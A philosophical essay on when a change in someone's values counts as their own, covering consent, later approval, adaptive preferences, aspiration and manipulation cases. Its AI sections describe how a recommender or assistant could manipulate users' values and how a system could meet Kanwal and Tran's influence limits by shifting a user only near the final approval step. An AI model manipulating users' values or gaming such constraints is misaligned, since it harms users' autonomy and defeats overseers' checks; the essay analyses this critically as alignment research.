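| | Earlier self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Staying as they are | 10 | 1 |
| Changing | 2 | 9 |

Let $w$ be the earlier self's weight, between 0 and 1, so that the later self's weight is $1-w$. If both selves get a say about both outcomes, the totals are

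$$\text{staying} = 10w + 1(1-w) = 1 + 9w,$$

$$\text{changing} = 2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w.$$

Changing is the better option when $9 - 7w$ is greater than $1 + 9w$, that is, when $w$ is below one half. The result therefore depends on which self has more weight.

But if the person stays as they are, the changed self never exists. Suppose that only the selves who exist in an outcome can score it. Staying then scores 10, because the person keeps the earlier values throughout. Changing still scores $9 - 7w$, because the earlier self exists before the change and the later self exists after it. This is at most 9, so staying scores higher at every weight, even if the earlier self's weight is zero.

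The scores are the same in both versions, so the recommendation can reverse solely because a merely possible self is counted or left out. Bykvist's lesson and Pettigrew's idea of adding up the selves that make up a person's life both favour leaving that self out. But this gives the earlier self an advantage. If the person changes, their earlier self's disapproval counts against the change, whereas if they stay, no later self exists to disapprove of staying. Even if the later self scored changing at 11, above anything in the table, changing would be recommended only if the earlier self had less than a ninth of the weight.

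All of this assumes that the two selves use the same scale, so that a 9 from one means as much as a 9 from the other. Their preferences don't guarantee this. If we double both of the later self's scores, to 2 and 18, the later self still ranks the outcomes in the same order and prefers changing by the same proportion. But in the version where staying always won, changing now scores $18 - 16w$, which beats 10 whenever $w$ is below one half. To compare the options, we therefore have to decide whether the later self cares twice as much or only uses bigger numbers.

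Pettigrew's answer is to match intervals on the two scales. For example, going from a bad headache to no headache may matter as much to the person after the change as before, so that difference could serve as a common unit for everything else. The method needs some value that the change did not alter, and it becomes less convincing as the change gets deeper. Research on illness shows how hard such comparisons can be. Villiger notes that people with serious conditions such as paraplegia and kidney failure consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine having those conditions. The healthy people may be predicting badly, or the patients may have come to value different things or may be using the scale differently.

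Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a future self like another person whose interests must be balanced against one's own, which leaves out the original difficulty of understanding that self as oneself. I find this less damaging than the problem of scales. People sometimes make decisions for a self they can't identify with, and it seems better to give that self's interests some weight than none.

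Weighting has a more basic limit as a test of endorsement, though. A weighted total may show that a change is the best compromise between two selves, but that doesn't mean the earlier self, who gave it a 2, approved of it. The total also doesn't reflect where the later self's scores came from. If Elsa's later self has enough weight, and the cult has made her enthusiastic enough, the calculation favours joining.

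### Consenting to an experience

Doctors face a practical version of the first problem when they offer a treatment that may change what a patient values. Informed consent normally requires the patient to understand the relevant consequences. Villiger describes a dispute over psychedelic-assisted therapy, which can change people's values and personality through an experience that is hard to describe in advance. Some ethicists doubt that patients can give informed consent to it. Others think they can if the consent process is unusually thorough, and point out that nobody objects to consent for psychotherapy, which can also transform people. One answer is that psychotherapy usually works slowly. This seems important because a patient who dislikes where the sessions are leading can stop going.

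Consent doesn't ordinarily require a person to know everything about the life they are choosing. If it did, Paul's argument would make consent nearly impossible. Prospective parents can know that they will sleep badly, that their priorities will probably shift, and that most people can't predict exactly how. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that others have a moral duty not to interfere when someone chooses a transformative experience to discover who they will become. On his view, a friend who blocks the choice because it is uninformed would take away the person's chance to find out.

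Sometimes other people cause such a change without offering a choice. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) lists as open questions whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have such an experience, or to try to prevent one. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a podcast episode with Paul, discusses social media, where people may have little basis for deciding whether to start using a product if using it will change what they want. Finley agreed at most to watch videos, and was never asked about becoming a different sort of person.

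Someone can consent to an experience without endorsing the values it brings. As 1000-Word Philosophy notes, war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A recruit might volunteer knowing this, and consent to the risk of becoming callous while hoping that he won't. If he does become callous and no longer minds, he can't complain that nobody warned him. But he never approved of callousness beforehand, and the war helped make him the person who is now content with it.

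## The view that approval afterwards decides

If later approval decides, the recruit who comes home callous and no longer minds has endorsed becoming callous. That is hard to accept, but so are some results of letting the earlier self decide. Someone with severe depression may see no point in recovering, and a child may see no point in learning to read. Both are usually glad afterwards, and hardly anyone thinks their earlier reluctance should count against the change.

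The later self also has better evidence. After a year of concerts, Daniel remembers how jazz used to sound to him and knows how it sounds now, while his earlier self knew only how it sounded then. His memory of the old view may be unreliable, though. The later self also has to live with the result. If a man of fifty is glad he became religious, it would be strange to tell him that the change isn't his own because he would have refused it at twenty.

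Parents, teachers and therapists commonly defend what they do by appealing to later approval. For example, a parent might tell a child who hates practising the piano, "You'll be glad I made you." *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses a careful version of this view by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who saw parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent".

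Howard sees several advantages in this view. Parents have to think about what their particular child will come to care about, which helps when people reasonably disagree about what is good for children. Parents can also apply the view when they don't know what the life they are choosing is like. Hearing parents of a deaf child, for example, can ask deaf adults whether they are glad of the choices their own parents made. And parents don't have to show that a decision is the best possible one for the child, which few parental decisions are.

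In the version Howard examines, the child has to endorse the decision itself, reasonably and with adequate knowledge. A son whose father quadrupled his college fund by playing slot machines may be happy with the money without endorsing the gamble.

### Why gladness can mislead

People often use this reasoning on themselves. Harman (2009) starts *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow, so she concludes that she should work. The reasoning seems fine in this case, but it can fail in others. Suppose a drug would warp her perceptions so that she made terrible choices and was delighted with them. Her delight would be unreasonable, and expecting it would give her no reason to take the drug.

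Harman focuses mainly on cases where the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and be glad it existed, so she concludes that she should conceive now. This is bad reasoning, because if she waited she would be a better-prepared mother and would find it easier to get an education. Yet if she does have the child, her gladness will be reasonable, even if she admits that things would have gone better had she waited.

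The girl seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something later, and that you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs: if you knew that better evidence would make you 90% confident of something tomorrow, you should arguably be 90% confident today. Beliefs are always meant to be true, so you can treat your better-informed later self as an expert. Preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom you love, and that changes. The mother is glad because she loves a particular child, which is a reason the girl doesn't have yet because the child doesn't exist.

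The girl would be glad either way. If she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then, so the same reasoning would support both conceiving now and waiting. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the reasoning but doesn't think it explains what. People who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that they can't go wrong, but the girl can. Choosing the option she would be *more* glad about doesn't solve the problem either. A mother of four who can barely support her family might know that a fifth child would leave them all much worse off. She would still be more intensely glad of the child than of having been prudent, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

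Another of the cases is about values directly. Someone who is lazy, a bit of a wimp and fond of challenging authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. The army would make them tough and respectful of authority, and they would come to value being that way. Harman argues that this expected change in values isn't a good reason to join. Being glad about a choice later is normally evidence that it was a good one, but not always. It may not be, for example, when someone can't identify with the person they would otherwise have been, which seems likely here.

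Later gladness seems likely after any deep change in values, so it is weakest as evidence in the cases where people most want to rely on it. Howard complains that reasoning from later gladness then works for little beyond cases like getting children to bed.

A defender of later approval can fairly reply that Harman is asking whether the choice was right. The young mother's devotion to her child may be as much her own as any value could be, even if she should have waited. So one can accept all these cases and still hold that later approval shows a change to be endorsed. But later approval doesn't help a parent, a therapist or a government that wants to change someone and needs to know in advance whether that is permissible.

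### Wants that shrink to fit

A hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Elster (1983) used this fable in *Sour Grapes* to introduce adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Elster points out that this makes it hard to justify keeping them from him by appealing to what he wants, even though he loses nothing by it if all that matters is whether people get what they want.

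The fox's wants changed without anyone setting out to influence him, and the same can happen to people. Suppose a woman wanted to be a doctor, but her country barred women from medical school, and she now says that medicine never really suited her. She approves of where she ended up, but if her wants could adapt without limit, she would have approved of any outcome, and nobody could use her approval to decide what to do for her. Richard Holton makes this point in a preface to Elster's book, and adds that the fox would simply have been better off with the grapes.

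But giving up on the impossible is often sensible. Holton contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately train themselves to want what the world offers. The fox's wants change through a process that works "behind his back". Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks a lot of ordinary adaptation falls in between. For example, someone who burns old photographs and tells himself to get over a former lover is neither following a Stoic regimen nor fooling himself, whereas the fox has acquired a false belief about the grapes. Adaptation also differs from resignation, in which people still want something but have learned that nothing they do makes any difference, or that their happiness doesn't matter.

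The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences with a test that Breakey describes. An adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it would endorse it after examining it. She must be able to keep it autonomously, even if she didn't acquire it that way. Breakey's example of Amy shows the test's appeal. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practice tennis relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and she loves tennis. Taking it away from her because of how she came to love it would only harm her again.

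The test's weakness is that Amy applies it using the values she has now. A woman who has learned to think little of herself does the same, so she may examine her modest wants and find them about right.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader, who has written about women living in poverty, counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and they might change it under scrutiny and in better conditions. It doesn't have to be irrational or unconscious. Khader also warns outsiders not to mistake a hard choice for a damaged preference. A woman who risks HIV to avoid angering her husband may care about her health as much as anyone, but she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused him.

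Khader's account deals well with serious deprivation, but it makes flourishing the standard instead of approval. She admits that people who really don't want to flourish are a difficult case for it. The account also doesn't apply to Elsa, because a love of jazz is compatible with a flourishing life. Even a judgement about what is good for someone may depend on when it is made. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time and unobjectionable from the perspective of another.

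### When the influence also produces the approval

The central objection to relying on later approval is that an influence strong enough to change someone's values can also make them approve of the change. Howard discusses a simple version of this objection from the philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this later endorsement had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist could try to justify the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but the only reason she will be glad is that she will have had the treatment.

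Howard thinks Rawls moved too quickly. All values have causes, and a pianist may owe her love of music entirely to lessons she didn't want. Her approval can still count if she has developed views over the years that give her independent reasons for it, but approval that the treatment implanted adds nothing. Howard's point is fair but incomplete, because an effective cult also gives its members reasons for their values and plenty of practice in defending them.

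Another response is to count only some kinds of approval, for instance approval that lasts. That would exclude the delight a drug produces, provided the drug wears off. But it also favours whoever changes people most thoroughly. Elsa will probably be more settled in her gratitude after ten years in the cult than after ten weeks, and she may have lost the friends who could have made her question it.

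Full disclosure works better against deception than against coercion. If Finley learned that the recommender system had picked those videos only to keep people watching, and still approved, the approval would count for more than it did before. But Elsa already knows about the coercion and the drugs, and may have come to see them as a kindness.

Amy's approval of her love of tennis is convincing largely because she is away from her parents when she gives it. Distance would also expose a habit that Breakey describes, in which people who can't have something dwell on its defects, then stop pretending as soon as they can have it. If Elsa spent a year outside the cult and lost interest in jazz, that would be good evidence that her approval had depended on the cult. But the people around her during that year could also influence her. If she lives with her sister, she will hear her sister's opinion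 of the cult, and its leaders can say that her family changed her mind.

A supposedly true story that Howard takes from the writer A. J. Liebling is a counterexample to all of these repairs. An old man from the Fratellini family of circus clowns explained on television in Paris why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but that some people would now take a poor view of that sort of thing. He still approved in old age, he knew what his father had done, and he was presumably long out of his father's control. Yet it seems obvious that his father shouldn't have broken his legs.

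Howard's own repair is to consider what the person would think under each alternative. Later approval supports an action if the person would reasonably be glad it was done and, had it not been done, would reasonably have regretted that. The clown would probably have been just as glad to keep his legs intact, so his gratitude can't favour breaking them. His gratitude is also suspect, because breaking his legs closed off most other lives, and he may have talked himself into loving the one he had left. Gladness at having healthy legs would not be suspect in this way, so the comparison favours leaving them alone.

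Comparing the approval that would follow each choice often doesn't settle which one to make. Harman argues that parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that provides some hearing, even though, if they didn't, they would later be glad and reasonably so. This argument relies on the claim that it is worse to be deaf, which Howard doesn't accept and many deaf people dispute. The child would probably grow up glad either way, and reasonably so, so the parents have to decide on other grounds. Much of education may be similar, since many adults who never learned an instrument don't miss it.

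Elsa would also have been glad either way, since she was content before the cult found her. To get the right answer, we have to discount her gratitude because drugs and coercion produced it. But then we are judging the change by how it came about rather than by her later approval.

### Final approval as a constraint on AI

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make later approval a formal requirement for AI systems. They assume such systems will inevitably shape what people want, and they try to define limits on that influence. In their model, a system interacts with a person over a series of steps ending at $T$. The person's preferences at step $t$, written $\theta_t$, include passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to several constraints.

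One of these is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ stand for everything that happens over the period, including the changes in the person's beliefs and preferences. Now take the preferences the person ends up with, $\theta_T$, and ask how dissatisfied they would be, by those standards, with what happened. Their dissatisfaction, $D_{\text{refl}}$, is high if they would have preferred some readily available revision of it. The system has to keep it below a set tolerance:

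$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

An app would fail this test if its users looked back on a year of scrolling and wished they had spent it differently, while a strict language tutor whose students complain at the time but are grateful later would pass. Approval is necessary but not sufficient here, because it is only one constraint among several, and that is easier to defend than letting approval decide alone. But a system could satisfy this constraint by changing $\theta_T$ until the person approved of everything, as could a system that maximised its user's final reward function. The proposal therefore meets the objection only if the other constraints rule out such changes.

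*Inner coherence* requires little conflict between different kinds of preference, such as someone's daily wants and their deeper values. A thorough conversion might meet this condition, because once Elsa's friends, habits and ideals all revolve around jazz, she has few conflicting preferences left.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This rules out much lying, but a system might still shift someone's values through repetition, or by cleverly choosing which truths to tell, without leaving them more mistaken about anything.

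*Bounded influence* addresses the objection most directly. It compares the person's expected preferences with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran limit both the gap at each step and the total gap over the whole period. With tight enough limits, no system could turn Finley into a jazz obsessive within weeks.

But these limits restrict how far someone's values move and for how long, not how they are moved. Suppose an interaction lasts 100 steps, the gap from the baseline may not exceed 10 points at any step, and the gaps across all steps may add up to at most 60. A tutoring system that permanently moves a student 1 point at the first step reaches a total of 100, which breaks the second limit. A manipulative system could move a user 10 points for only the last five steps, which include the moment when the user's approval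 counts. Its total would be 50, so it would meet both limits.

Kanwal and Tran offer the model as a sketch and do not specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the tolerances. They mention that requiring endorsement over a longer window would make a late shift less effective. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is wrong in cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may harm them.

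The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires a system that is unsure what a person wants to keep their options open, including their ability to go on changing their mind. This comes closest to explaining what was wrong with breaking the boy's legs, or with a cult that cuts its members off from everyone else. But the protection weakens as the system becomes more confident about what the person wants. A system that has made someone's preferences simple and steady can be very confident, so the person loses the protection once the influence has worked. The constraint would help Elsa only if it applied even when the system was certain that she wanted to stay.

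## The view that each step must be something learned

Daniel couldn't fully approve of loving jazz before he knew what there was to love. He approves now, but Elsa also approves of her new values. The difference seems to be what happened in the weeks between, when Daniel heard more in the music at each concert while the cult drugged and pressured Elsa. On the view that each step must be something learned, a change counts as endorsed if every stage left the person with a better grasp of what matters than the stage before, so neither the earlier self's judgment nor the later self's is enough to settle the question.

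### Working towards a value one only half understands

Callard calls this kind of learning *aspiration*. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she rejects two common pictures of how people come by their values. The first is that outside forces shape people's values, which leaves out the work people put in. The second is that people decide what to value. But while Callard was becoming a philosopher, she didn't really know what a philosopher was, and by the time she knew enough to decide, she already was one.

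Callard's main example is a music student. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade, but only Brad would be happy to get one without understanding music at all.

When Jane enrols in a music appreciation class, she can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of it. The grade and the thought of being cultured appeal to her, though she is embarrassed that they matter to her. Callard says that Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that stands in for a better reason she doesn't have yet. Its "proximate face" is what appeals to Jane as she is now (the grade), and its "distal face" is the worth of music as the person she is trying to become would see it. Callard counts these as two faces of one reason. Someone who already loved music and separately wanted a good grade would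 have two reasons, but it would be odd for a music lover to take a music appreciation class.

By the middle of term, Jane promises herself chocolate if she listens for a bit longer. Callard describes aspirants as copying mentors, repeating exercises without knowing what getting them right would be like, and pretending to enjoy things they don't enjoy yet. But Jane would give up the chocolate if it stopped bringing her closer to the music. If a slow movement bores her, she suspects she is missing something, because she judges her boredom by the standards of a listener she hasn't yet become.

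Eventually she listens without the chocolate and can say what she was looking for. She now understands her reasons for enrolling better than she did at the time.

Jane's later self is therefore a standard, but only as far as she appreciates music, which is what Jane was trying to do. Her later approval of something doesn't make it right. If the course had turned her into a snob who mainly enjoyed being seen at concerts, she would have failed at what she set out to do, even if she was pleased with herself.

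This also softens Paul's puzzle about choosing a life one can't imagine. Thomason, in a review of *Aspiration*, quotes Callard's remark that moments of decision are part of "a longer transformative journey". Jane can take one class, see a little more and then decide about the next. Parenthood allows less of this, because a couple can spend years learning to want a child but can't try being parents for a few months and then stop.

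Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He wanted to enjoy the running too, and he kept at it until he did. He had ordinary reasons for each run, and they changed as running got easier and he noticed more in it. He may be right, but his story supports the view about endorsement as well as Jane's does, because he wanted the new value before he had it and understood it better as he went along.

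His passing remark that all of Callard's aspirants have people to imitate is more troubling. Elsa had plenty of such people too. If she had worked hard to become like the older members, she would have looked a lot like Jane, so the view needs some way to tell learning from diligent imitation.

### Moves that remove an error

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks we can rationally prefer one outlook to another without a neutral measure that both sides accept, and that the common assumption otherwise gives up on reason too early. *Explanation and Practical Reason* (Taylor, 1989) proposes that we look at the move from one outlook to the other. The move is a gain if we can give a convincing account of it as an advance in understanding, and can't give an equally plausible account of the reverse move.

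He takes his first examples from physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Theories based on inertia dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause, which explained both the cannonball's motion and why the Aristotelians had been stuck. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of their rivals. In particular, they couldn't explain how much control over nature the new science later gave people, since on their view such practical knowledge should never have amounted to much.

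In personal life, we can sometimes see directly that a change in our views is a gain, because it clears up a mistake. Taylor describes Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and who has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can, he knows that he loves her. He doesn't have to measure his old and new views against some further standard to see that the new one is better.

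Pete's case is about values. He screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings and feels cheated all the time. He has been assuming, without ever quite thinking it, that the family owes him more because he is the eldest. He would never have accepted that as a principle, and once he recognises the assumption, he can't go on believing it. His view of what people in a family owe each other changes, and he is confident that he has grown up a little.

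Pete's change looks like his own because his earlier self was already committed to rejecting the assumption behind his behaviour. He might well have refused beforehand to become a more considerate brother, but that refusal would have come from a confusion. On this view, Elsa's change doesn't count as her own, since drugs and coercion don't clear up a confusion. The answer about Finley depends on whether the videos helped him hear something in jazz or only made the music familiar.

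Taylor claims only that the new outlook is better than the one it replaced, not that it is final. He allows that some disputes, especially between very different cultures, may have no such resolution. He also accepts that someone who gains understanding may be less happy afterward and may lose something valuable.

### Values that take in the old ones

Sometimes a person holds two conflicting values, neither of which is a mistake. Someone who has always been blunt may come to care about tact without deciding that honesty was an error. Ruth Chang's work suggests how this change could be a gain even though it corrects no mistake.

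*All Things Considered* (Chang 2004) asks what people are doing when they say that one option is better "all things considered". If one candidate for a philosophy job is more original and another knows more history, a hiring committee can weigh these strengths against each other because both are parts of philosophical talent, a more comprehensive value that determines how much each counts. Chang thinks the same is true when the considerations are much less alike, even if nobody has a name for the value that joins them. For example, two secretaries in the 1950s could agree that one boss's behaviour was worse than another's before anyone called it sexual harassment.

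Chang is writing about judgements made at one time. If her idea also applies to change, the blunt person would have learned something if they came to value, say, respect for the listener, and could now see when to put honesty first and when to put tact first. They would still value honesty, with a better understanding of its purpose.

One worry is that people could invent a grand value to justify any combination they liked. Chang calls such inventions "Frankenstein" values. Her test is whether someone who weighs the parts differently could be making a mistake. If a beauty pageant judge gives 90 percent of the marks for poise in a swimsuit, a real value lies behind the scoring only if we can say that the judge is mistaken, rather than just using a different formula. Some philosophers aren't persuaded that comprehensive values are needed at all, and *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive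 Values* disputes Chang's case for them, but her test is still useful here. If the cult's leader decides how much loyalty counts against honesty, and members who disagree are disobedient but never mistaken, then "harmony" in the cult is just the leader's formula.

### Asking 500 people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to turn these ideas into a measurement. They wanted a set of values that developers could train AI models on and that the public would accept. They tested their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished within about 15 minutes.

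It begins with an interview in which each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants advice. In another, a parent can't get a 10-year-old to do his homework. The last asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what a good answer should take into account. If they gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person had paid attention to.

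The model drafted a *values card* from the answers, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. The card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. The list is meant to leave out practical criteria. When you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, it matters that the place is open, but only the intimacy you hope for reflects your values. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

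They then needed to know which values were wiser. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by it, the person no longer needs the other. This could be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, as in Taylor, or balances it with other things that matter, as in Chang.

GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser, or answered "not sure." If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links.

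In the headline results, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said theirs was in a fair position. An appendix, however, describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. These findings differ because someone can consider their value's position fair without preferring the value ranked above it. Only the appendix's version would suggest that people approved of a change in their own values.

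### Judging a stranger in a story

A bigger limitation of the votes is that the people in the stories are invented. In one story, the narrator used to believe in discipline, stuck to routines and ended up exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spends hours happily reading and realises that curiosity is a better route to achievement. GPT-4 wrote the story in stages. It first worked out what both values were "really about", then what the narrator had come to understand, and then how each item on the old card should change. Its instructions were designed to make the change in values look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

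A participant who votes yes therefore approves of someone else's change, as described by a writer whose job was to make it appealing. The participant hasn't gone through the change and may not hold either value. Prospective, retrospective and stepwise endorsement all have to come from the person who changes, so the vote doesn't count as any of them.

Taylor's test also involves asking whether the reverse story would be equally plausible, and here one is easy to write. Someone who has always followed their curiosity owns a telescope and a cello and has written half a novel. A friend persuades them to practise the cello every morning for a year, and they realise that without discipline their curiosity never got them anywhere. Many readers would probably say that this person had become wiser too.

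The researchers found only one small cycle in the graph, meaning a set of values in which following the links leads back to the start. That would be good evidence of a shared sense of direction if participants had judged each pair of values in both directions. If the model mostly wrote stories in one direction, there would be few cycles even if people were easily swayed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants. Showing one group the story and another group its reverse would help measure this.

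One result that comes closer to first-hand experience is from the 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%. As votes came in, this value rose in a ranking that gives extra credit for beating values that have themselves done well, but it fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the procedure brings expertise to the top. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one value and about 13 conversations.

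The researchers suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants, which would be a clear improvement but would make agreement harder to get. One participant, who opened by calling abortion murder, told the chatbot that she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. She plainly regards this as something she learned. Other Americans would regard it as a loss, and a vote on her story would probably divide Americans much as abortion does.

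### A requirement for AI systems

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and the institutions around them use "thick models of value", which would record why someone holds a value and how it relates to their other values. A ranking of preferences can show that Finley now prefers jazz clubs to the cinema, but the ranking would be the same whether he had reflected on it or been manipulated. With the reasons recorded, a system could require a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an old one from the person's own perspective, for example because it corrects an omission.

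The paper makes learning step by step a condition that software might have to meet before it treats a change as genuine. Edelman and colleagues imagine assistants that look after a user's values in this way. If someone says they want to live healthily, the assistant would ask what they care about in being healthy instead of just optimising their blood tests. The answer might be the joy of moving around.

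An assistant could also suggest joy, and a user could agree because it sounds nice. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what people would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. They make this point against systems that store values as plain text, but it also applies to the moral graph, where a model asks the questions, drafts the cards and writes the stories. They list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating someone.

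### Good changes that nobody sought

The man whom the government nudged into adopting wasn't aspiring to anything. Callard's account also seems to leave out the many other people who come to care about something because they fell in love or had to look after a sick parent. She doesn't even count a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" as an aspirant, unless the traveler is looking for something more specific.

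Callard suspects that nobody acquires a value entirely passively, though she told Marshall that she was still working on the argument. The adoptive father fits her suspicion. He adopted the child because of a nudge, but he had to get to know the child himself. Callard also allows that people can start out thinking they know what they will get from, say, a career, and only later discover how much they have to learn about it, so aspiration can begin after the change does. Finley therefore also counts as aspiring, at least partly, because he went to concerts and read books once the videos had hooked him. That seems reasonable, since Callard holds people responsible for their values to the extent that they acquired them by aspiring.

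Taylor's version doesn't require anyone to seek a change, and Pete didn't seek one. But it does require a mistake to correct, and the father wasn't mistaken in not loving a child he had never met. Klingefjord and colleagues call this kind of move a "shift in focus". Going from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment is one, because neither value is a wiser version of the other. Someone who gives up research to raise a family has made a similar shift, and it would be absurd to say they can't have endorsed it.

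A defender could say that the father did learn something, namely that this child is worth loving, even though he wasn't wrong before. His change would then pass the test, but the test would be much easier to pass. A man who tires of family life and leaves it for his research could also say that he had discovered what was worth loving.

### A convincing story of learning

Suppose Elsa's cult used a course instead of drugs. The teachers explain that people bored by jazz are afraid of strong feelings. Each week Elsa uncovers more of this fear, and by the end she is free of it and loves the music. She would describe her change just as Pete describes his. He too adopted a description of his feelings from other people, one his parents had given to a social worker. Having a confusion cleared up may feel the same as being persuaded that one was confused.

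Callard answers part of this by saying that "you cannot learn what is not the case". On her account, nobody can aspire to a bad value, so a recruit who comes to prize callousness has learned nothing, whatever he believes. But we can apply this rule only if we already know which values are good, and people who disagree about a change usually disagree about that too. The rule also doesn't help with Elsa, because jazz is worth loving and the false part is the story about her fear.

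That part can sometimes be checked. If Elsa cried at films and fell in love easily before she joined, she probably wasn't afraid of strong feelings. A former member might also tell an equally convincing story in which leaving the cult was the moment of insight. By Taylor's test, neither story would then establish a gain, and we should suspend judgement until someone finds better evidence.

A learner can also look at how the teacher handles disagreement. Callard says that she is very susceptible to flatterers, who tell her that she is already who she should be. Argument protects her, because flatterers avoid it and never admit to having lost one. Elsa could tell her teachers that some people are bored by jazz rather than afraid of something. If they reply that she only says this because she is afraid, no objection she makes could count against them. But a more patient manipulator would concede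 the point, thank her and carry on with the course, and Elsa would trust the next lesson more.

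## The view that the way the change came about decides

Many philosophers think the difference between a real education and a patient manipulator's course matters, even if Elsa can never tell them apart. They hold that a change in values is a person's own only if it came about in an acceptable way, and that approval before or after can't make up for a bad process. They developed this view largely in response to Harry Frankfurt, who held that the origin of a desire makes no difference to whether it is someone's own.

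Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In an example quoted in course notes from Pomona College, an addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own". If another addict were happy to be moved by his craving, Frankfurt would count it as his. Frankfurt can judge both cases without knowing how either man became addicted.

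Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later and stricter statement by Frankfurt. Frankfurt wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits reasonably well with the rest of their psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He was discussing when people are responsible for their actions, which is a slightly different question from endorsement, since a man can be responsible for acting on a prejudice he disowns. But Frankfurt also thought that these conditions make a desire the person's own.

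### Beth's new values

Alfred Mele's best-known objection is a story about two philosophers. Ann works tirelessly because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but finds other things more fulfilling, so she does only what her job requires. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he secretly has a team of psychologists and neuroscientists find out what drives Ann and implant the same values in Beth. Beth becomes as devoted as Ann, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them wholeheartedly.

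Frankfurt's conditions imply that Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's, which is hard to believe. Mele also describes a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she acts on them the next morning. She doesn't seem to be to blame, even though she has no reservations about what she does.

Frankfurt accepted such results. Nobody chooses all the causes that make them who they are, and he saw no reason why it should matter whether those causes were natural forces or another person's schemes. His reply is stronger than it first appears, because whether the dean acted wrongly is a separate question from whether the values are now Beth's. The dean wronged Beth, but the person who now loves philosophy is Beth, and a second secret operation to restore her old values would wrong her again.

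He also seems right that the difference doesn't depend on scheming. If a brain tumour had reversed Beth's values overnight, they would seem no more her own. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, treat cases like this, where a natural force causes the change, as the usual problem for theories that blame the manipulator. The main rival theories say that the new attitudes bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life, which would be equally true whether the tumour or the dean's team caused them. So the origins of a change can matter even if it makes no difference whether anyone planned it.

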